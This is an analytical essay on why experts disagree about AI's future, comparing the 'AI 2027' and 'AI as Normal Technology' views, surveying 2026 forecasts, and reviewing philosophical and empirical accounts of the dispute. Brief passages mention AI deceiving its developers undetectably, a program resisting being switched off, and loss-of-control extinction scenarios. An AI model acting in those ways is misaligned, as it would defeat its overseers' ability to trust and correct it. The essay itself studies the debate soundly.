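# Why experts disagree about the future of AI: evidence, or views of how technology changes history

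## What the experts disagree about

Experts who study the same artificial intelligence (AI) systems and the same test results expect very different futures. Some think AI will remake the world within a few years. Others compare it to electricity, which changed almost everything but took decades to do so. Much of the argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and about whether AI is one more general-purpose technology. Economists use that term for a technology, such as steam power or electricity, that spreads through most of an economy and prompts further inventions.

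### Two views, and a doubt about both

The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, splits the superintelligence view into three claims. The first is that within a few years AI systems will do most of the work of building better AI systems, and each improvement will speed up the next, a feedback loop called recursive self-improvement. The second is that this loop will quickly produce systems far more capable than the most capable people at nearly every cognitive task. The third is that those systems will change the world very soon after they arrive, perhaps packing a century of technological progress into a decade. The best-known version of this view is a detailed scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). It predicted that superhuman AI would have a larger impact over the following decade than the Industrial Revolution had.

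The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor named the rival view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count even electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They argue that a technology reaches society in stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, companies build products on it, and people and firms decide whether to use them. The last stage is diffusion, the spread of the technology into everyday use, including the changes in skills, organisations and law that use requires. Each stage can only move so fast, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the big economic and social effects to take decades, with people in control throughout. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference keynote from July, Narayanan (2026) stood by the framework "unless and until there is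 some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as an example.

The two camps are closer than their titles suggest. Their joint 2025 essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, faster and cheaper. The *AI 2027* group agreed that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that if strong AGI were in use within a decade, things "would not be normal at all". They still disagree about whether anything like it is coming soon, and whether a company could build it in a laboratory or only through long contact with the real world.

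A third group doubts that anyone can see far enough ahead to choose between these pictures, and offers no date of its own. Narayanan and Kapoor share part of this doubt. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they call AI's social effects three to five years out "anyone's guess", even considering only the abilities AI already has. They point to a forecast of 2026 written in 2021 by Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of *AI 2027*. It was remarkably accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about the social effects, as Kokotajlo conceded. The doubt is also a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, since their own estimate of "decades" is a long-range prediction too. Their best reply is that the pace of past technologies is a better guide than anyone's picture of the world new technology will produce.

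### How wide the gap is

Forecasts from 2026 are decades apart, but they answer different questions. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest estimates of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Metaculus is a website that pools its users' forecasts, about 1,900 of them on the question below. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) covers a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of prediction. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts of growth from economists and others.

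| Who answered, and when | What has to happen | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI beats top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
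| Metaculus users, second half of 2026 | Someone announces the first "general AI system", which must pass a fixed list of tests | Median November 2030; middle half of forecasts 2028 to 2036 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that a commercial AI system outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of tasks, at no more than five times the cost | Median 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens before 2100 (80% likely) |
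| Economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues, October 2025–February 2026 | Yearly growth of US GDP in 2045–49 | 2.5%, or 3.5% if AI progress by 2030 is "rapid" |

Some of the spread comes from how the questions are worded. Metaculus's median forecast for a "weakly general" system is September 2027, three years earlier than for the full version. The full version requires, among other things, that a single system reliably pass a two-hour conversation test with probing judges, according to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction-market copy of the question.

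The gap between the AI Futures Project and the expert panel is harder to explain by their different definitions. The AI Futures Project gives an earlier date than the panel, even though its AI has to beat the top experts and the panel's only has to beat a very good professional. The panel's question does add conditions, since the system must be on sale, affordable and good enough in every occupation to convince most of the panel. Someone who holds the superintelligence view will think those conditions add little time. Narayanan and Kapoor think the step from an impressive laboratory system to a product that works everywhere is the slow part. So the two sides would disagree even about how much the difference in definitions matters.

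The dates of the surveys matter too. The panel answered in the spring, but a November report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had the largest effect on the AI Futures Project's forecast. Others also changed their forecasts late in the year. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade or more, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* he expects it by 2030. The researcher Ege Erdil still has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation, according to Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

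The economists' answers differ in kind from the rest because they expect even rapid AI progress to raise economic growth only modestly. On average they gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, yet their median growth forecast was close to the recent rate of 2.4%. In the "rapid" scenario, where AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, they still expect growth of only 3.5% in the late 2040s. One can therefore accept the superintelligence view of what AI will be able to do and still disagree with nearly all of its predictions about the consequences.

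The experts are also unsure of their own forecasts, so they don't form two firm camps. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for only about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts. Each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half.

### Whether AI transforms society, and whether that is good

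How much a person expects AI to change is a poor guide to whether they welcome the change, though public debate often treats "AI will change everything" and "AI will be a disaster" as one opinion. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (2026), by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, separates the two. Believers in the dominance doctrine expect that whoever first builds superintelligence will gain overwhelming military and economic power. Believers in the extinction doctrine expect much the same machines at much the same speed, but think people will lose control of them. Believers in the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over many human tasks without overturning the economic and geopolitical order, and they range from delighted to gloomy. Amadori and colleagues work at ControlAI and Conjecture, two organisations that warn about superintelligence, and their categories are open to dispute.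 For example, they place Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, under "replacement" even though both predict dramatic progress. The distinction between expecting change and welcoming it holds despite this problem.

Estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity mix the two questions. Amadori and colleagues list 50% for Geoffrey Hinton and 0% for Yann LeCun, both winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. Someone could answer 0% because they think AI will never become powerful enough, or because they think it will but people will control it. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* disagree mainly about the size and speed of AI's effects, and a reader could agree with either and be hopeful or afraid.

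### Five things to disagree about

Even when experts set aside whether AI's effects will be good or bad, they can disagree about transformation because they differ over present facts, forecasts, causes or definitions, and their values still tend to influence the dispute. Evidence can in principle settle disagreements about facts, forecasts and causes, but not about definitions or values. It can still show people what their definitions leave out and what they would give up by acting on their values.

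Some of the disagreement is about the present, including how much AI is already speeding up AI research. METR, which had staff inside Anthropic for three months, estimated that the company was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. But Lifland and colleagues note that METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. At the low end of that range AI is a useful tool for researchers, while at the high end something like the feedback loop may have begun. Better measurement can narrow the range if companies let outsiders measure.

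Precisely worded forecasts can be checked by waiting. Williams recalls that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of events. He found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected slower progress, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. These forecasts are mostly about what AI can do, where the superintelligence camp does best. They don't show how fast society changes in response.

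Disagreements about causes are harder to settle, because people can agree on what happened and still disagree about why. Karger and colleagues give an example from the labour market. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that after generative AI spread, employment of US workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% in relative terms. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall in Denmark, but it was unrelated to which firms had adopted the technology, so something other than AI may have caused it. More data on firms could settle that question. No such data exist yet for the largest causal question in the AI dispute, which is what would happen if AI took over AI research. *AI 2027* predicts that progress would explode, while Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a bottleneck, a slow step that nobody can skip, such as gathering data from the real world.

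Experts disagree partly because they define terms differently, which is easy to overlook. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six things that people may be timing when they talk about AI "timelines", including the arrival of a particular ability, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, and the death of everyone. The joint essay in Asterisk contains a subtler example. The *AI 2027* group treats strong AGI as something a company could have running on its own computers, while Narayanan and Kapoor treat it as a joint property of a system and its environment, so a machine cannot have it in the laboratory alone. The two camps could therefore agree on every test score for the same machine and still disagree about whether AGI had arrived. Using two separate terms would resolve that disagreement, but they would still face a causal question that the definition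 had hidden, which is whether a system needs years of use in the world to become that capable.

People can accept the same forecast and still disagree about a policy because their values differ. One example is a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. Economists forecast that it would lower the share of people in the US labour force by two percentage points, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the survey by Karger and colleagues. Someone who prizes output and employment will see that as a drawback, while someone who thinks people should be free to leave bad jobs may see it as the purpose of the policy.

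### What "philosophical" can mean

Data can eventually decide the main question in the dispute about AI's future. A historian in 2060 will be able to say whether AI transformed society by 2035, at least after choosing a standard for "transformed". People who call the dispute philosophical sometimes mean that no data could ever decide it, but that is true only of disagreements about values, and about definitions once people have separated them from the causal claims inside them.

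A weaker meaning is that the question is empirical but the data will arrive too late to guide policy. Around 2050, anyone will be able to look up growth figures for the late 2040s, but governments have to act on judgement before then. Lifland and colleagues think it is urgent to pause or slow frontier AI development now. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures against superintelligence will make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. A government that waits for complete evidence has in practice rejected the pause.

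In the third meaning, the answer depends on a choice of method that the data don't determine. One such choice is the prior, the probability a person gives a claim before taking new evidence into account. Williams puts the sceptic's prior bluntly: "Crazy things rarely happen." Suppose a sceptic gives the superintelligence view a 1% chance and an enthusiast gives it 30%. Both then see a result that is ten times more likely if the view is true than if it is false. By the ordinary rules of probability, the sceptic should move to about 9% and the enthusiast to about 81%. They are now further apart in percentage points than before, though neither has made a mistake.

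The prior often comes from a reference class, the set of past cases a person uses to predict a new one. Some of the economists who expected little change in growth cited electrification, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. Lifland and colleagues mostly extended recent trends in AI research itself. No measurement shows which comparison is right, and each side can find the other's choice odd. Narayanan and Kapoor openly described their essay as stating a worldview, not defending a proposition.

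More evidence can still settle disputes over priors. A second, independent result of the same strength would raise the sceptic's estimate to about 50% and the enthusiast's to 98%, and a few more would bring them together. But this works only if both interpret the results in the same way. If the sceptic thinks the first result was merely twice as likely under the superintelligence view, perhaps because it came from a benchmark rather than a workplace, then 1% becomes 2%, and the two will stay far apart for years, even after a long run of such results.

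## The argument that the dispute is philosophical

People's priors and reference classes may come from their beliefs about how history works. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) describe the debate about AI's future as a set of "subjective, philosophical disagreements" over technological change. They think experts who disagree about AI disagree mostly about the history and future of technology in general, and much less about AI systems themselves. They ask only why people differ over whether AI will transform society, not whether its effects will be good or bad. They released the paper in August 2025, but the text dates from January of that year, before *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* came out.

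### Two camps, each with a strong and a weak form

Fisher and Severini call the two sides transformationalists and skeptics. Transformationalists believe that AGI is on the horizon and will change society profoundly. Skeptics all doubt that AI can or will live up to such expectations, but for very different reasons. Fisher and Severini divide each camp into a strong and a weak form, according to how its members deal with uncertainty.

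Strong transformationalists think the transformation is inevitable. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, argued in 1983 that technology was heading for a "singularity", a point at which progress is so fast that its curve is almost vertical. He thought we could be more certain that this would happen than how. In 1993 he gave three reasons to expect it: technological progress keeps accelerating, superintelligent machines would set off an explosion of intelligence, and people who see how much they could gain by building such machines first will do anything to build them. The inventor Ray Kurzweil went further, with a law of accelerating returns that he traced back to the Big Bang. Fisher and Severini also include Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), Suleyman leaves out the cosmic story but still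 treats exponential growth in technology as beyond doubt.

Their example of a weak transformationalist is the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He argued in 2009 that humanity will reach a "posthuman" condition only if current technological trends continue and superintelligence is feasible. He thought both were likely but not guaranteed.

Weak skeptics also make long-range forecasts, but think transformationalists use the wrong model. The forecaster Theodore Modis, for example, fits S-curves, which level off, whereas Kurzweil fits exponentials. Strong skeptics doubt that anyone can make meaningful forecasts so far ahead, or think short-range forecasts deserve attention instead. Fisher and Severini count Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, as a strong skeptic, along with the economist Daron Acemoglu, who limited his estimate of AI's effects to the next ten years. They also include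 the philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn, because of their doubts about artificial minds.

The labels "transformationalist" and "skeptic" are not exact opposites. A strong transformationalist is very sure what will happen, while a strong skeptic like Acemoglu declines to say what will happen after ten years. Fisher and Severini have no category for people who are sure that AI *won't* transform society. Narayanan and Kapoor don't fit the labels easily, since they expect changes as large as electricity's but reject most of what transformationalists believe about how and when those changes will happen.

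### Three questions and three possible worlds

Fisher and Severini argue that anyone with a view on AI's long-term effects has answered three questions, often without noticing, and that the possible answers "are not liable to scientific proof".

Fisher and Severini first ask whether intelligence can exist outside biology, and whether we would recognise it if it did. If only living things can be intelligent, engineers can enhance brains but can never set off an intelligence explosion in machines. If machines can be intelligent, people still have to agree on what would count as a sign of it. Computers already do many well-defined tasks far better than people, but few observers conclude from this that computers understand anything. Fisher and Severini also mention the "frame problem", the difficulty of telling which facts matter in a situation without a rule for every possible case. They conclude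 that intelligence depends partly on what the observer believes, so no test can simply measure it.

People also have to decide what period of time to reason about. Kurzweil starts from the beginning of the universe and predicts the 2040s and beyond, while Acemoglu looks only a decade ahead. Writers who work on the longest scales have no agreed methods, and they use terms such as "accelerating change" that most historians and social scientists don't. Fisher and Severini think this is why the long argument between Kurzweil and Modis makes no progress. They partly blame universities, which mostly ignored the subject and left others to work out methods for it.

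The remaining question is whether innovation will outrun bottlenecks. Fisher and Severini assume that as technology becomes more complex, bottlenecks become harder to recognise and take more knowledge to break. Each innovation, however, adds to the stock of technology that later inventors can draw on. They compare the growth of bottlenecks (B) with the growth of innovations (I) and get three possible worlds:

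- **Stagnation (B > I):** each new innovation takes more time and effort than the last.
- **Steady state (B = I):** problems may get harder, but new ideas keep pace with them.
- **Singularity (B < I):** each innovation makes the next one cheaper, so progress feeds on itself.

None of these has to be permanent. Kurzweil's law belongs to the Singularity world, and Fisher and Severini associate economists like Acemoglu with the steady state. Modis objects to calling any outcome inevitable, because a war or an economic crisis could change it.

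This is a useful way to sort people's expectations, but it isn't yet a testable model. Fisher and Severini give no unit for counting bottlenecks or innovations. They also treat exponential growth as the mark of the Singularity world, which is misleading because an economy that grows by a steady 2% a year is also growing exponentially, and it takes 35 years to double. A growth *rate* that keeps rising would set the Singularity world apart.

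Fisher and Severini conclude that transformationalists carry the heavier burden of argument. In their view, anyone who believes that AGI is coming has to argue that machine intelligence is possible and recognisable, that history follows much the same pattern over very long periods, and that technology will keep advancing exponentially. They think a strong transformationalist must be certain of all this, which takes "a sort of faith in technology", but they accept that weaker transformationalism is easier to defend. They also conclude that AI researchers have no special authority on such questions, and that the debate needs many more political theorists, epistemologists and philosophers of history, science and technology.

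### Two other lists of hidden assumptions

The Cosmos Institute, which runs fellowships for technologists interested in philosophy, reached a similar diagnosis in 2026. The Cosmos Institute's *The five philosophical disagreements underneath every AI argument* starts from the idea that evidence "underdetermines the conclusion", meaning that the same evidence fits more than one view. On this account, people fill the gap with their answers to five questions:

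- whether language models could be conscious
- whether governments should regulate AI before harms appear or learn from them as they come
- whether more capable systems tend to have better values, or intelligence can serve any goal at all
- whether language models can produce new explanations or only recombine old ones
- whether AI will replace workers or make them more productive

Only the question about minds clearly overlaps with Fisher and Severini's list. The question about regulation is largely about values, since it depends on how much someone would give up to avoid a disaster that may never happen. The last two look fairly empirical. The physicist David Deutsch, for instance, holds that language models can't make conjectures beyond the patterns in human writing. AI systems proved famous conjectures in 2026, which counts against this, although the Institute anticipates the defence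 that such results only extend existing lines of inquiry. That defence is fair if Deutsch's supporters say in advance what a truly new explanation would look like. If they don't, no result could count against them, and the question will look more philosophical than it is.

The Institute also observes that people who define a mind by what it does tend to expect discoveries from language models, while people who tie minds to living bodies tend to doubt that making the models bigger will lead to much. This pattern seems plausible, but the Institute gives no data on how strong it is.

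Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, looked for hidden assumptions in the academic literature on AI and human extinction. In September 2024 they searched two large academic databases and found 233 entries. Removing duplicates and papers that weren't mainly about the subject left 81, and at least two of the researchers read each one. Many of the papers assumed that AI would become conscious or autonomous without explaining how, and few defined AGI clearly. Numerical estimates of the probability or date of a catastrophe were very common. Almost none of the papers discussed what AI development depends on, such as chips, investment, data centres and politics.

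The review gives some support to Fisher and Severini, because it shows that published arguments often rest on unstated ideas about minds and technology. But Bareis and colleagues also call these futures "wishful worries" that policymakers shouldn't prioritise, which doesn't follow, because a badly argued paper can still have a true conclusion. They searched for phrases like "existential risk" and "rogue AI", so they would have missed people who expect AI to transform society without a catastrophe. Many of the most influential forecasts, including *AI 2027*, aren't journal articles. Since nobody has reviewed the skeptics' papers in the same way, we can't tell whether skeptics make fewer hidden assumptions or just different ones.

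### Whether the machine has to be really intelligent

Searle's doubts about artificial minds come from a thought experiment he published in 1980. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains, Searle imagines himself alone in a room, following instructions for answering questions written in Chinese. He matches symbols by their shapes and passes the answers out under the door. People outside think that someone in the room knows Chinese, but Searle doesn't understand a word. He argues that a computer running a program does nothing more than he does, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

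The most common reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise all the instructions and do the work in his head. He would then *be* the whole system, and he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for hamburger. Some philosophers think that even then a mind distinct from Searle's could understand Chinese. Boden, another of Searle's critics, argued that people understand English, not their brains, so it is a mistake to look for understanding in the part of a machine that carries out the instructions.

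Searle did not hold the view that Fisher and Severini attribute to him and McGinn, which is that intelligence comes only from biological evolution, so machines probably can't have it. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, replying to a review from March 1990, he denied believing that only neurons could produce a mind. He wrote that another system "might use a different chemistry" as long as it could do what brains do, just as aeroplanes fly without feathers. He also thought that we should in principle be able to build computers that outperform people at many kinds of activity.

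McGinn's *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) addresses a different problem. It argues that some natural property of the brain produces consciousness, but that human minds can't grasp this property, much as a monkey can't grasp what an electron is. That wouldn't necessarily stop people from building something conscious. Kuhn's summary, *McGinn's Ultimate Mystery (Mysterianism)*, which McGinn checked in June 2026, quotes him as saying that consciousness is "not that hard to construct" from an engineering point of view. McGinn's reason was that it evolved early, in animals with simple brains.

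Boden gives even less support to the view that machine intelligence is impossible. In Oxford University Press's *On the Singularity, emotions, and computer consciousness* (2016), she was asked whether AI could surpass human intelligence and answered "In principle, probably", because there is "nothing magical" about the mind. So the best-known doubters on Fisher and Severini's list mostly doubt that programs are conscious or that AGI is near, and they don't claim that machines can never do what people do.

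Most of AI's effects on society depend mainly on what machines do. If AI systems can do the work of a million researchers, they will change the economy whether or not they understand what they are doing. The philosopher David Chalmers, quoted in Commonweal, defines intelligence as a matter of "what they can do" and treats consciousness as a separate question.

In a 2014 review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Searle argued that computers can't decide to rise up and kill us because they have no real motivation. Hibbard replied in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (2014) that the danger lies in how AI behaves, and that many of the dangers don't require malice. Hibbard is right, because a program that resists being switched off poses the same practical problem whether or not it really wants to stay on.

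Fisher and Severini could reply that machines may need real understanding to behave intelligently, perhaps because they can't pick out the relevant facts in a messy situation without it. If so, AI would keep failing at work such as management or design, where a good result is hard to define. Acemoglu made a similar prediction in 2024, arguing that when nobody can define the desired outcome, AI will learn by copying people and so won't do better than them. AI's success in mathematics doesn't refute this prediction, since proofs are easy to check.

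This is a good reply, but it makes the question empirical, because if AI fails at management for lack of understanding, people will be able to see it fail. We would still be unable to tell whether a system that never fails at anything also understands or feels. That question matters very little to whether the system transforms the economy, though it matters a great deal to whether we owe it anything.

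### What evidence has already settled

Fisher and Severini check one long-range model against data. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to the growth of the internet and expected the share of people using it to level off at about 72%. Fisher and Severini point out that the US figure is now around 92% and still rising, and use this to show that S-curves need as much scrutiny as Kurzweil's exponentials. The example is also a problem for their own argument, because Modis based his prediction on a belief about the path of a technology, and later data showed that the prediction was wrong.

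The rest of the forecast was no more accurate. Modis (2005), in *The end of the internet rush*, put internet use at 68% in the US, 45% in Europe and 8% elsewhere. He announced that the boom years were over and that significant growth in the rest of the world would have to wait "a couple of decades". About 6 billion of the world's 8.3 billion people now use the internet, according to *Life on the Internet adoption curve* (2026) from APNIC, which hands out internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region. Even if every American and European is online, so are almost 5 billion of the roughly 7 billion people elsewhere, or about two-thirds. Most of the growth came during the two decades in which Modis expected little.

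In Modis's defence, he described the figure as notional, and one bad forecast doesn't refute S-curves in general. He could raise the ceiling and fit a new curve. Fisher and Severini could say the same about Kurzweil, and conclude that people choose the kind of curve first and adjust it to the data afterwards. They would be partly right, but a forecaster who has to keep raising the ceiling should become less confident in the method, and so should anyone following the forecasts. Evidence of this kind can therefore change people's views, though slowly.

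The three questions aren't equally hard to answer with evidence. Whether innovation outruns bottlenecks can mostly be settled by measuring and waiting, and economists already measure how much progress a given amount of research produces. How far ahead to forecast is a harder question, because a hundred-year forecast takes a hundred years to check. One such forecast can now be checked. The historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal production and predicted in 1909 that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, but it didn't. There are too few cases like this to show how much trust such forecasts deserve, so Fisher and Severini have a good point here.

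Reluctance to make long-range forecasts matters less now than it did when Kurzweil and Modis were arguing about the whole of history. Many people who hold the superintelligence view now expect the decisive changes before about 2030. That is within the ten years that Acemoglu was willing to consider in 2024, so this reluctance is no longer a reason to ignore their predictions.

"Scientific proof" is also too high a standard. No forecast can meet it, not even one about tomorrow's weather, but data still improve weather forecasts. Fisher and Severini's argument is easier to defend if they mean that governments have to act before much of the evidence is available. That is a weaker claim than the one at the end of their paper, that the questions "may never be fully answerable".

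### Who has to prove what

The best argument for an unequal burden is that transformationalists need several things to be true at once, while a skeptic is right if any one of them fails. If Fisher and Severini's three requirements were independent and each 80% likely, the chance that all three hold would be only about 51%.

However, Fisher and Severini's requirements fit Kurzweil much better than they fit today's superintelligence view. *AI 2027* doesn't depend on machines having genuine understanding. It also doesn't assume that history has always followed one pattern, since it predicts a break with the past. Its scenario needs only a few years of very fast research, whatever happens to technology in the long run. People who hold this view do need to support two big claims that aren't on Fisher and Severini's list, that AI can take over AI research and that bottlenecks won't stop that research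 from speeding up.

The demand for certainty has a similar problem. Fisher and Severini are right that nobody can be certain AI will transform the world, but Lifland and colleagues offer only probabilities. That makes them weak transformationalists, so the harshest part of the argument doesn't apply to them.

Skeptics who make forecasts also have assumptions to defend. Someone who shares the economists' modest growth forecast for the late 2040s has to believe either that AI won't greatly speed up research or that something else will hold back growth if it does, and also that electricity and computers are the right comparison. A skeptic can avoid these assumptions only by refusing to predict anything, and then can't tell a government that it has nothing to prepare for. Refusing consistently is also hard. Fisher and Severini class Boden as someone who rejects long-term prediction, but Chace,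 in *Professor Margaret Boden's talk*, reports her telling a Cambridge audience that anyone who expects AGI within the next century will be disappointed.

Fisher and Severini's best response would be that the two kinds of forecast aren't equally plausible at the outset. Economies have grown at modest rates for a long time, and most predictions of a sudden break have failed. Bareis and colleagues quote the philosopher David Thorstad, who calls the singularity hypothesis a set of "extraordinary claims" that need equally extraordinary evidence. This position is reasonable and justifies giving the superintelligence view a low prior, though how low depends on the reference class. Understood this way, the burden of argument is the same as the prior and adds no information to it.

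It can also take less evidence to justify preparing for something than to justify believing it will happen. People insure their houses against fires they don't expect. A government could agree with the skeptics that AI probably won't transform society within ten years, put the chance at 10%, and still spend a lot of money preparing.

The case for consulting a wider range of experts is mixed. If the disagreement is about history, it makes sense to ask people who study history. But company leaders did fairly well in Todd's comparison of forecasts, and Fisher and Severini offer no evidence that philosophers or political theorists would have done better. Fisher and Severini could reasonably answer that nobody yet has a good record of predicting how society will respond to AI, and that historians and political theorists have the most to offer on that question.

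### Whether it matters where an idea came from

Fisher and Severini spend much of their paper tracing current beliefs back to the Singularity movement, which formed around Vinge's and Kurzweil's ideas. They note that Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments in *Superintelligence* and relied on surveys of experts instead. They suspect that the surveys brought the same ideas back in unnoticed, because many of the respondents had probably picked them up from the movement. They argue that Suleyman gave up Kurzweil's belief that the universe has a purpose but described technology itself as a force with its own fate.

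This history can't show that the beliefs are false. Skeptical ideas have a history too, and an argument isn't worse because someone made a similar one earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces Searle's Chinese Room argument back to Leibniz, who imagined walking around inside a thinking machine as if it were a mill and finding only parts that push one another. Another forerunner was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who called his 1965 report on the field *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*.

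Where a belief came from does affect how much evidence it provides when many people share it. Agreement among a hundred researchers is strong evidence if they reached the same forecast independently, but it counts for much less if they all got it from the same few books. This is the most useful part of Fisher and Severini's history, and it is a good reason to give less weight to the surveys that Bostrom used. It's hard to say how much less, because the surveys don't show how many respondents were influenced this way. The objection also has little force against forecasts that extend measured trends, as those of Lifland and colleagues mostly do. A critic of those forecasts would need to show that the trends will end or that they measure the wrong thing.

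## The argument that the dispute is about causes and forecasts

The best evidence that the dispute about AI is empirical comes from a study of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews that often features AI researchers and technology executives. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) breaks guests' arguments into premises and looks for the first real conflict. The revised version of September 2026 covers episodes 1 to 493. It finds that guests who disagree about whether AI will wipe out humanity, or about what it will do to jobs, mostly disagree about what causes what and what will happen next, and much less often about values. If the dispute is philosophical, they should contradict each other on points that evidence can't reach, but a claim about causes or the future is true or false whatever anyone prefers.

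### How the study works

Language models picked out what each guest said about AI and rewrote it as conclusions, each with a list of premises. Two models did this independently, and a third compared their answers and produced a final version. The final version contained 1,943 conclusions, and the models gave every premise one of five labels: factual, forecast, causal, definitional or evaluative (a judgement that something is good or bad).

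The models also added premises that an argument needs but the speaker left out. For example, people who warn of human extinction rarely say that it would be bad.

The models then paired each optimistic conclusion on a topic with each pessimistic one and looked for conflicting premises. A conflict counted as a "root" if it didn't follow from another conflict in the same pair. For example, if two people disagree about how many jobs AI will destroy only because they disagree about whether robots will learn to do physical work, the disagreement about robots is the root.

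People use some kinds of premise much more than others, so a simple count of roots would be misleading. Truong and colleagues therefore compared each type's share of the roots with its base rate, its share of all the premises in the pair. If 30% of the premises are causal and conflicts arise at random, about 30% of the roots should be causal too. A higher figure means that causal premises are at the root of disagreements more often than chance would predict.

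### LeCun against Yampolskiy

Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy are about as far apart as two experts can be. Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, against LeCun's roughly zero, according to Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*

In the 2025 version of the podcast study, LeCun's argument has 12 premises. He expects AGI to arrive gradually, as researchers improve abilities such as memory, reasoning and planning. He thinks intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and that designers can control how AI behaves. He also expects society to add better guardrails as systems improve, much as engineers made jet engines safe over decades. He concludes that doom scenarios are implausible because they assume a sudden superintelligence that wants power.

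Yampolskiy argues from 31 premises that it is impossible to control a superintelligence. In his view, developers don't design modern AI directly. Its abilities emerge from a training process that they understand poorly, and they discover some of those abilities only after release. He also argues that no test can rule out that a system is deceiving its developers, that people don't share a single set of values for it to follow, and that one failure could be fatal.

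In that version, the models had to choose a single root for each pair. They chose the conflict between LeCun's claim that people can control AI through design and Yampolskiy's claim that nobody can control a superintelligence. Most of what the two men say about catastrophe follows from this conflict. The only evaluative premises are five that the models added to Yampolskiy's side. One of them is that the destruction of humanity would be bad, which LeCun would surely accept.

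The example supports the empirical account, because the two men want much the same outcome and disagree about whether people can achieve it. But the models labelled the root of the disagreement "factual", even though no superintelligence exists yet. Both men are predicting what would happen if somebody built one. The root is therefore closer to a forecast or a causal claim, and it is harder to check than the label implies.

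Choosing a single root also hides a second disagreement. In his comparison with jet engines, LeCun assumes that engineers can keep improving a technology after things go wrong, while Yampolskiy thinks the first serious failure may leave no chance to try again. They could agree that control is possible in principle and still disagree about whether anyone would get enough attempts to achieve it. The revised version allows several roots for each pair, which suits cases like this better.

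### Where optimists and pessimists disagree

The table shows the average share of roots of each type in the revised version by Truong and colleagues, with the base rate in brackets. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference between the share and the base rate.

| Type of premise | Extinction | Jobs | AI companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% (28.6%)* | 37.8% (29.0%)* | 42.3% (24.0%)* |
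| Forecast | 25.7% (10.7%)* | 47.8% (18.9%)* | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Factual | 19.0% (38.6%)* | 7.5% (33.8%)* | 6.9% (34.2%)* |
| Evaluative | 11.1% (16.6%)* | 6.7% (15.8%)* | 29.6% (25.7%) |
| Definitional | 4.0% (5.5%) | 0.2% (2.5%)* | 10.4% (4.1%) |

The 7,477 pairs on extinction come from only 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions, so one unusual argument can affect dozens of pairs. Truong and colleagues therefore resampled the conclusions instead of the pairs, which makes the significance test stricter. The causal result for jobs only just passes, with a plausible range for the difference of 0.4 to 17.3 percentage points. The companionship results are the least certain because they rest on just 34 optimistic and 25 pessimistic conclusions.

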